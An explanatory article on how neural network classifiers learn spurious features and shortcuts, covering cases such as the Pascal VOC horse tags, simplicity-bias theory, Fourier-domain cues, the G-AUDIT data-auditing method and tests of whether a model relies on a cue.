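# Detecting spurious features in neural networks, including cues visible only after the input is transformed

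## What a spurious feature is, and how one can be present but unseen

A neural network learns to sort inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, from labelled examples. It can score highly by relying on a spurious feature, something that accompanies the label in those examples but has nothing to do with the task. A well-known case comes from Pascal VOC 2007, an object-recognition benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a small copyright mark in a corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier with excellent test accuracy and found that it recognised many of the horses by the tag. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they cut the tag out of the picture, and its answer for a picture of a Ferrari changed from "car" to "horse" when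 they pasted the tag onto it.

According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and for years neither the benchmark's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags. The tags could not be spotted from test scores.

That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically, rather than a neural network. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested beside it gave almost the same output with or without the tag. But it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added at the edges to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had looked through explanations for all 20 classes by eye and missed the network's use of padding. Neural networks can pick up the horse tag too.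 In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network that learned to flag horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures responded to the tag, and also to the bars and fences around the horses.

### The terms

A cue is any property of an input that carries information about the label. The outline of a horse is a cue, and so is the tag. A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the task is about, so it may not predict the label in other data. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious feature, such as classifying a picture as a horse because it has the tag.

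Decodability and reliance are easy to confuse. Decodability is how well someone can predict a cue from the input or from a model's internal activations (the numbers its units pass to one another). Reliance is how much the model's output changes when only the cue changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models for which the source tag was equally decodable from the pictures, but only one of them relied on it.

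*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the name "shortcut learning" for a set of problems that had gone by other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. (Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it.) The paper's toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location all do equally well on data of the original kind, so only data that differ systematically from the training set can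 distinguish them.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no unified formal definition of a spurious feature. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both of the others. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded 287 papers and found it in 12. Many more papers called a correlation spurious because it does not hold on new data (126 papers) or because it is irrelevant to the task as the researchers conceive it (104).

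Moonlight and tides, an example from the same article, show how these definitions differ. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two vary together although neither causes the other. A model that predicts tides from night-time brightness therefore relies on a spurious correlation in the statistician's sense. The model is sound under the stability definition, since the link is as regular as the moon's orbit. Whether it is sound under the intention definition depends on what the person who asked for it wanted. A harbour master who wants a forecast may accept the model, but an engineer who wanted the tide read from pictures of the water would not.

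An audit has to start with what the designer intends the model to learn, because the data doesn't determine this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of classifying pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the designer wants birds sorted by their bodies, but relevant if the designer wants them sorted by habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds, from those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better data collection can remove the correlation with the signature, but the correlation with water will remain in any representative sample.

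A feature's correlation with the label does not show whether the feature is spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the review "the pizza was amazing", written in a community that likes pizza, where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, yet a test based only on single-word correlations treats the two words alike. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be usefully defined without knowledge of the domain. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks the label often does depend on the feature that researchers regard as spurious. Deleting a cue to test whether a model relies on it may therefore change the correct answer as well as the model's, as can happen when the cue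 is "not".

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label, $f$ for the network and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in this expression refers to the spurious attribute. If the attribute predicts $y$, using it lowers the loss. The harm shows only in the loss for particular groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, where the attribute suggests the wrong label.

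The loss doesn't determine which of several predictive cues a network learns, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to favour whichever is simplest to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a simple feature and a complex one each predicted the label perfectly. In one dataset, every example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Scrambling the complex feature left the networks' accuracy perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

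*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and photographs, isolates the features that a spectral analysis ranks as most important to the networks, and finds that the networks do respond to the photographs after all. The original test measured reliance in the full network, where a feature can be present without changing the output.

Simplicity can even outweigh accuracy. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data from two hidden variables, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, and then questioned each trained model on $n = 900$ probe points that covered the combinations of the two evenly. Their score is

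$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's two-way decision on probe $i$. The score is 1 if the decisions follow the shortcut alone and −1 if they follow the core feature alone. Subtracting the score of a statistically optimal classifier gives the bias. With a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

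More data helps only up to a point, at least if networks behave like efficient compressors. That is the hypothesis of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, in which a learner picks the rule $p$ with the smallest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because of the rule's errors. With few examples, the first term dominates, which favours a crude shortcut. As $N$ grows, the bits saved by a more accurate rule begin to outweigh its longer description. That rule may be the intended one, or it may exploit quirks of the data's sources. In experiments on coloured digits, where colour was the simple shortcut and small watermarks were the complicated cue, the features that networks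 used shifted with $N$ as the theory predicts. An auditor therefore should not rely on a large dataset to prevent spurious features, or assume that the cue a network uses is simple.

The tendency to learn simple features first can also depend on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, ordinary gradient flow learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first, whereas spectral gradient flow, an idealisation related to the Muon optimiser, learns them all at the same speed.

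### A proof for one small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze the whole process mathematically in a simple setting. Each input is a string of $d$ coordinates, each +1 or −1. The true label is the XOR of two coordinates, which depends on whether they agree, so neither alone predicts the label. Another coordinate, $x_3$, is the spurious feature, and it matches the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples, the minority group. The network has two layers of weights. The first feeds a layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and the second sums their outputs. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples.

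At first the weights on $x_3$ and the weights on the XOR pair grow by the same factor at each step. Both also receive an additional push, which is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large for the weights on $x_3$, and this advantage compounds. After a number of steps proportional to $\log\log(d)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the network's answer on a typical input is the sign of $x_3$.

A second phase then takes up most of the training. The network already classifies the majority of examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to further learning, and growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially weak. By the end, the network classifies almost all of the majority correctly and almost all of the minority incorrectly. The same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR if $x_3$ had carried no information.

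The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the fraction of exceptions to the shortcut approaches zero as the inputs get longer. The correlation is probably weaker in most real datasets. For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In the simulations with larger $\lambda$, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and some neurons began to learn the XOR signal around step 500. The spurious feature never disappeared, and it was in different neurons from the signal. Experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) had already shown both effects. A network that has learned its task properly may therefore still contain the cue, so finding the cue there does not establish that the network uses it as a shortcut.

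### One picture written three ways

Anyone who knows about the horse tag can see it, but other cues can't be seen, even by someone looking straight at them, until the input is transformed. A representation is one way of writing down an input, and a transformation is a function that converts an input from one representation to another, or alters it. For example, a grey picture of four by four pixels might have the values 3, 1, 7, 5 in every row, with higher numbers for brighter pixels.

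| Representation | The picture |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Four rows, each 3, 1, 7, 5 |
| Brightness histogram | Four pixels at each of the brightnesses 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| Fourier spectrum | Average brightness 4; a wave that repeats once across the width, strength 2.83; a wave that repeats twice, strength 1 |

The histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness but doesn't record their positions, so shuffling the pixels would leave it unchanged. It makes an overall difference in exposure between two classes obvious but shows no shapes.

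The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, which are regular light and dark stripes of various widths and directions. The number of times a wave repeats across the picture is its spatial frequency. To find how much of a wave a picture contains, multiply each pixel by the value of the wave at that spot and add up the results. The wave that repeats twice across four pixels has the values +1, −1, +1, −1, so for the row above the sum is 3 − 1 + 7 − 5 = 4, and dividing by the four pixels gives a strength of 1. For a row of $N$ pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ the general formula is

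$$F(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N},$$

where $k$ is the frequency. The size of the complex number $F(k)$ gives the strength of the wave (after scaling for the number of pixels) and its angle gives the phase, which is where the stripes fall. A full picture needs the same sum over rows and columns together. Someone who keeps both strengths and phases can rebuild the picture exactly. Plots of a spectrum usually show the strengths alone.

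Filtering means removing some of the waves and converting back to pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and lighting. In the small picture, it removes the wave that repeats twice and leaves rows of 2, 2, 6, 6, so the left half is dark and the right half is bright. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, which carry edges, fine texture and noise. In the same picture, it leaves rows of +1, −1, +1, −1, which form a faint stripe.

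Suppose the stripe came from a particular camera, and this camera took every picture of one class. In an ordinary photograph with 256 levels of grey, a ripple one level high is practically invisible. It runs across the whole frame, so cropping the picture or covering the object does not remove it. In the spectrum, it is one isolated peak. If the stripes fall in the same place each time, a network can detect them with a single weighted sum of pixels, the kind of operation its first layer already performs. Geirhos and colleagues mention almost invisible, predictive high-frequency patterns like this.

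A cue that people can see only after the image is transformed could remain even after they removed every feature they can name. The Fourier transform changes the image's usable information, meaning what a given observer or model can readily extract, without adding any information. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that low frequencies can also serve as shortcuts in texture images.

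Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first. *Position* (2026) explains that frequency here refers to how quickly the network's output varies as its input changes. Spectral bias does not mean that networks prefer the low frequencies of an image.

### The order of work in an audit

An audit sensibly starts with the checks that need no model and leaves the open-ended searches until later.

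1. Audit the data. Compare where the examples of each class came from and what else differs between classes. A count of source tags per class would have exposed the Pascal VOC problem before anyone trained on it.
2. Test the named cues, meaning those that the auditor has thought of and can describe, measure or edit. The basic tool is ablation: remove or neutralise the cue and measure how the output changes. Adding the cue where it does not belong, as with the Ferrari, is a useful counterpart.
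3. Look for unnamed cues. Attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its influence on the output, can draw attention to something that nobody suspected, though the aeroplane padding is a reminder that people can look at such maps and still miss it.
4. Examine other representations. If a model still performs well after the named cues are gone, filter the inputs or transform them in other ways, and see which versions still allow it to predict the label.
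5. Confirm the candidate. Change that cue and nothing else, on fresh data, and check that the model's output follows. If a search turns up nothing, put a planted cue into the data on purpose and run the search again, to learn whether it could have found a cue of that kind.

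## Auditing the training data before testing the model

An auditor can learn a lot about which cues a model might exploit without running the model, starting with where the examples of each class came from. Some early work on detecting COVID-19 combined X-rays of infected patients from one dataset with X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so every difference between the two datasets predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts. They warn that testing on outside data may not expose the problem, because the same shortcut can work there too. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, studied 13 medical datasets, including X-rays, heart traces and discharge summaries,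 and found that hidden differences in how hospitals had acquired the data inflated estimates of model performance by up to 20% on average.

Comparing the classes by hand is practical for a few attributes. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that automates the comparison for every recorded attribute, whether it describes the patient (age, sex) or how the data was produced (clinic, year, image size). The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the method, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

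### Utility and detectability

G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. With $A$ for the attribute and $Y$ for the label, it is their mutual information,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result and adjust it for chance agreement, so that 0 means no association and 1 means that the attribute gives the label away. The scale is steep. If the label is evenly split and a two-valued attribute agrees with it 63% of the time, the utility is only about 0.05.

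A model usually receives only the image, not the patient's file, so it can use an attribute only if the image also carries that information. Detectability measures how well the attribute can be decoded from the input, with a correction for the label. The auditor splits the dataset into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute $A$ from the input, and collects its predictions for the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction $\hat{A}$ from a network that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat{A}$, again on a scale where 1 means full recovery.

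The correction is necessary because a network can predict an attribute that is not in the picture at all. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, which describes G-AUDIT's predecessor, demonstrated this with an artefact that did not exist. They left a set of skin-lesion photographs untouched, invented a yes-or-no attribute, and assigned "yes" more often to malignant lesions. Networks then predicted the attribute well above chance. They could do so only by judging whether a lesion was malignant and guessing accordingly. The remedy is to measure the information that the attribute and the prediction share among examples with the same label:

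$$CMI(\hat{A};A \mid Y) = H(\hat{A} \mid Y) - H(\hat{A} \mid A, Y).$$

The invented attribute was undetectable on this measure, with every confidence interval including zero. G-AUDIT makes the correction earlier by training a separate predictor for each value of the label, so no predictor can do better by telling benign from malignant.

The correction is right when the label shapes the input, as a disease shapes the look of a lesion, but not when the input leads to the label. Suppose the task is to predict death from hospital records, and disease and injury both kill but are otherwise unrelated. Among the patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have been ill, so disease and injury appear linked within that group. Drenkow and colleagues therefore skip the correction in such cases, which means the auditor has to know or assume whether the label influences the input or the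 input influences the label. For a dataset of clinical notes where the direction was unclear, they computed the results with and without the correction and found little difference.

Controlling for the label could hide real artefacts as well as imaginary ones. To check, Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some of the photographs at decreasing strengths, including some too weak for people to see. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the networks still identified the noisy pictures almost perfectly, and detectability was 0.997. At 0.01, detectability was only 0.05, but a permutation test, which compares the score with those from shuffled versions of the attribute, still detected the noise. At 0.001, the networks were close to guessing and the test detected nothing. The audit can therefore find a cue that is invisible to people if someone has recorded which pictures have it.

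### Translating the scores into lost performance

A utility of 0.05 means little to most people, so Drenkow and colleagues offer a way to convert it into a loss of AUC. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive cases that a model catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for calling a case positive varies. An equivalent definition is easier to use. If $s$ is the model's score, $x^+$ a random positive case and $x^-$ a random negative one, then

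$$AUC = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big).$$

A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank cases the wrong way round.

To convert utility into an estimate of harm, the auditor plants a synthetic attribute, or cue, in the data. The cue initially equals the label in every example. The auditor then reverses it in a random subset of fewer than half the examples, and more reversals give it lower utility. The cue is added to the inputs in a form that a network can easily detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. The auditor trains a model on these data and tests it twice, once with the cue related to the label as it was in training and once with the cue always pointing to the wrong label. The difference between the two AUCs estimates the largest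 drop that a fully detectable cue of that utility could cause. The auditor then looks up the estimate that matches each real attribute's utility.

Pavlak and colleagues had already examined whether the two scores predict harm. They compressed some of the skin photographs heavily and made compression more and more common among the malignant ones. The models' AUC fell below 0.5 on a test set with the association reversed. They then planted various artefacts with different strengths of association, in 36 combinations. The drop in AUC grew with utility, and among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops (the rank correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.80). The audit missed four of the 36, all with very light compression that left the models' AUC practically unchanged. The networks used to measure detectability were smaller and of a different type than those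 whose AUC fell, so the scores carried over from one architecture to another, at least for artefacts like these.

### The size of a picture after resizing

The main demonstration of G-AUDIT uses ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign. These were the scores:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
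| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes at the top of the table all concern how the pictures were taken and stored. An auditor who thought only of patients would probably have started with age, sex and skin colour instead. Age has some utility, but a network can hardly detect it in the picture. Skin colour is easier to detect but is unrelated to the label in this dataset. When the synthetic attribute had the same utility as the top attributes, it lowered a model's AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case, for example from 0.9 to 0.7. In that case, the cue always suggests the wrong diagnosis. The loss would probably be smaller in a new clinic where image size was unrelated to cancer.

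The scores for height and width are odd at first sight, because every picture had the same height and width by the time the networks saw it. Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped them all to a fixed resolution. Resizing removed the number that a person would look up and left a trace from which a network could recover it. Drenkow and colleagues say that the information survives "either directly or via proxy", and their experiment does not separate the two. It could survive directly because shrinking a large photograph averages away more of its grain than shrinking a small one does. It could also survive because pictures of a given size mostly come from one camera or clinic, whose colours, lighting or framing a network can recognise. An auditor could tell these apart by taking photographs from a single camera, saving each at two sizes, resizing all the copies to a common size and training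 a network to sort them. If it succeeded, resizing itself would be leaving the trace. (Compression and the camera's electronics leave traces of their own, which need separate tests.)

Either way, an auditor who suspected image size and standardised it would have had good reason to think the problem was fixed. Rerunning the detectability test after each such repair takes little effort and helps guard against that mistake.

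The ranking of attributes in that test depends on the metric. Drenkow and colleagues also report the attribute predictors' macro-averaged F1, a common accuracy score that gives every category equal weight. It was 0.736 for sex and 0.510 for image width, which reverses their order by detectability. The likely reason is that sex has two categories, so guessing does fairly well, while width has many bins and the rare ones lower the average.

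Results from one dataset do not carry over to another, even for the same disease. When Pavlak and colleagues screened HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin photographs from two sites, the most concerning attribute was the data source, followed by skin colour and the presence of a ruler or purple surgical ink, in that order. According to ICT Health, one clinic mainly saw patients at high risk of skin cancer, while the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly laid a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. A ruler could therefore predict cancer even though it reflects only that clinic's practice.

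### Reading the scores on text and tables

The two scores don't show whether a cue is spurious. The outline of a horse, for example, has high utility and high detectability in pictures of horses, but a model should use it. Drenkow and colleagues leave this decision to people who know the field, and their other two audits show how much those people have to decide.

One audit covered 5,201 extracts from medical records, in which models had to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. However, a model that relied on specialty alone could still treat groups of patients differently, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

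The other audit covered 34,386 intensive care records, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature is easy to detect because the table marks it with a negative placeholder, and it may reflect what the staff chose to measure more than the patient's condition. Missing values can themselves be cues, so the skin-lesion audit, which excluded every picture with a missing attribute, also calls for caution. Ventilator use was also highly detectable. It could be a legitimate sign of how ill a patient is or a record of one hospital's habits, and only a clinician could say which. Detectability varied with the type of model making the predictions, so a low score from a single network means only that this network did not find the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues therefore suggest using several types.

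The method also scores attributes one at a time and assumes faithfulness, meaning that any real relationship shows up as mutual information above zero. XOR, the rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, violates this assumption because each attribute alone can have zero utility while the pair completely determines the label. An auditor can also score pairs of attributes, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

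### Attributes that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT needs a column for each attribute it tests, and some cues have no column. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found that coloured patches appeared only in benign pictures in the ISIC data they used. A standard classifier had learned this association, and pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion could change its prediction to benign. The audit of ISIC 2019 covered only the seven attributes in the table above, so it could not have flagged a patch.

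Someone looking through the pictures could have noticed the patches and added a column for them. That is not possible with the cue planted in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023), a faint mask of random noise, different for each class, that covers the whole of some photographs. The mask represents something like a slight distortion in a camera's lens. Nobody would think to record the distortion, but many hospitals do record the camera. Columns for the device, site, date and software version are therefore worth including even when no problem with them is known, because each can stand in for many unrecorded cues, but only if those cues vary with it.

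Another approach doesn't use columns. Shortcut hull learning, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, aims to cover all the shortcuts in a dataset without naming any of them. It uses several types of model, since a cue that one type is slow to learn may be easy for another. Its coverage therefore depends on the choice of models. The method would miss a cue that none of them can extract, perhaps because the cue appears only after a transformation that none of them learns to perform, and a different model might still learn that cue later.

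*ShortcutProbe* (2025) also avoids attribute labels but starts from a trained model. It collects examples from different classes that the model assigns to the same class, because they probably share a feature unrelated to their true class. It then learns a set of directions in the model's embeddings (the internal vectors that represent each input) that captures what these examples share. It may miss a shortcut if it uses too few directions, or pick up irrelevant information if it uses too many. The method examines the model as well as the data, and it does not identify which feature each direction represents.

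### Cues that a model could use but doesn't

High utility and high detectability mean that a model could exploit an attribute, but not that any particular model does, as the two classifiers with the same horse tags showed. Finding the attribute in a model's embeddings does not establish that the model uses it either, because it shows only that the attribute can still be decoded after the model has processed the input. For example, *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a framework for detecting shortcuts in the embeddings of medical-imaging models, notes that demographic attributes can be recovered from radiology embeddings although they have no direct clinical relevance.

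*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) tests separately whether a dataset contains a cue and whether a model relies on it. The dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. The correct option in each question is a passage from a real document, and a language model wrote the wrong options, so a model trained on the questions might learn to pick the human writing. Xin first trained a classifier to tell the real passages from the generated ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. (Partial-input baselines, a standard check for language data, are similar but withhold part of each question.) The classifier's AUC was 0.562 overall, a weak but real signal, and 0.416 on questions about code. In the ten code questions Xin inspected, each wrong answer was the correct code with one small change, such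 as > in place of <, which left little for the classifier to detect.

Xin then trained one copy of a small language model on the original questions and another on a version in which every option, right or wrong, had been rewritten. Xin tested both models by restoring one wrong option to its original wording and measuring the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.021 for the first model and 0.027 for the second, so training on the original questions had not made the model more reliant on the cue.

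This is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. Each model had a single short training run and scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the original questions, where guessing gives 0.25. Models that learned so little had little chance to learn a shortcut. The reinserted wrong option was also machine-written, so a model that favors human-written text may not have chosen it. A longer run might give a different result, but the dataset's scores would not show this because they would be the same for both runs.

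## Testing whether a model relies on a named cue

Once an auditor has named a cue, the next question is whether the model relies on it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, write the condition for reliance, which they call use, as a formula. If $M$ is the cue and $f(O)$ is the model's output for an observation $O$, the model uses $M$ when

$$P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2))$$

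for some pair of values $m_1$ and $m_2$. The $do$ means that someone sets the cue and leaves everything else alone, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the source tag onto the Ferrari. Comparing pictures that happen to have a tag with pictures that don't is weaker evidence, because the two sets may differ in other ways.

The available tests run roughly from weaker evidence to stronger:

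| Test | What it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by subgroup | A record of the cue for each test example | The model does worse where the cue misleads, for whatever reason |
| Probe | The model's activations and a record of the cue | The cue is decodable inside the model |
| Ablation | A way to remove the cue | The output depends on the cue, or on the damage done in removing it |
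| Adding the cue | A copy of the cue | The cue pushes the output towards a particular class |
| Realistic edit | An editing tool and a check on its results | The output changes when the cue changes in a plausible input |
| Retraining | The training data and enough computing power for many models | The training procedure turns the cue into a shortcut |

Retraining gives the most control, but it tests a training procedure. For a verdict on one finished model, a good edit is more direct.

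### Accuracy where the cue misleads

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort examples into groups by label and cue. Their Waterbirds dataset, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water scenes, has four groups, and in two of them the background suggests the wrong kind of bird. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst. Standard training gave these results on test data:

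| Dataset | Label | Cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On their training data, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate even in the worst group, so the weakness appears only on held-out examples. The test also needs enough held-out examples in each group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. If a test group were that small and a model got 60% of it right, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

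Low accuracy in a group can have causes other than reliance on the cue. Some birds may be harder to see against a forest, and a network trained on only 56 waterbirds on land may have learned little about them. The direction of the errors helps distinguish these causes from reliance on the cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes cases where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often than when the cue is absent. For a cue such as the hospital, which changes many things at once, site-preserving cross-validation provides a related check by testing a model only on hospitals that contributed no training data.

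### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the cue from a model's activations. Its accuracy measures how well the cue can be decoded from those activations, but doesn't show that the model relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

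A small example, adapted from a proof by Su and Zhang, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's last hidden layer holds two numbers. One, $t$, is 1 if the picture has a source tag and −1 if it doesn't. The other, $s$, is 1 if the shape is a horse's and −1 if it is a car's. Model A computes the score $2s$ and model B computes $t + 2s$. Each classifies the picture as a horse if its score is positive. A probe that reads $t$ recovers the tag perfectly from either model. Now edit each picture so that a tag appears or disappears:

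| Picture before the edit | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Horse without tag | 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 |
| Car with tag | −2 → −2 | −1 → −3 |
| Car without tag | −2 → −2 | −3 → −1 |

Model A doesn't rely on the tag. Model B does, although the tag changes none of its four decisions, so an auditor should record scores as well as decisions. For a blurred horse with $s = 0.4$, model B's score would be 1.8 with the tag and −0.2 without it, so the tag would determine the decision.

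Decisions on unedited pictures can mislead too. If 45 of 50 horses and 5 of 50 cars have the tag, Model A classifies 90% of the tagged pictures and 10% of the untagged ones as horses, even though it ignores the tag.

Real networks also encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information probably came from the networks' pretrained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy was 61.4% when a similar network started from random vectors instead.

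A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Su and Zhang looked for a drone's radial velocity, meaning how fast it approaches or recedes, in networks that infer a drone's intentions from video. The best correlation between the probe's predictions and the true velocity was 0.08. But they had so little data, and it was so clustered, that their analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, a limit they checked by planting signals of known strength. Detectors can also report a cue that isn't there, as three of those in *SHORTKIT-ML* did for every batch of synthetic embeddings that contained none. An auditor can catch this error by running each detector on data without the cue.

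### Removing the cue

To ablate the cue, the auditor can mask it with a flat colour, blur it, or resample it by replacing that part of the picture with the same part of another picture chosen at random. The replacements should come from all classes, since a corner taken from another horse picture may have the same tag.

All of these methods leave artifacts that can themselves lower a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for masking in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there,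 so most of the original drop must have come from giving the network inputs unlike its training data.

Retraining after the removal avoids this mismatch, but it tests whether some model can do well without the removed pixels, not whether the original model relied on them. The new model may use something that the old one ignored. If several cues are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that when researchers use this procedure to compare attribution maps, the scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness.

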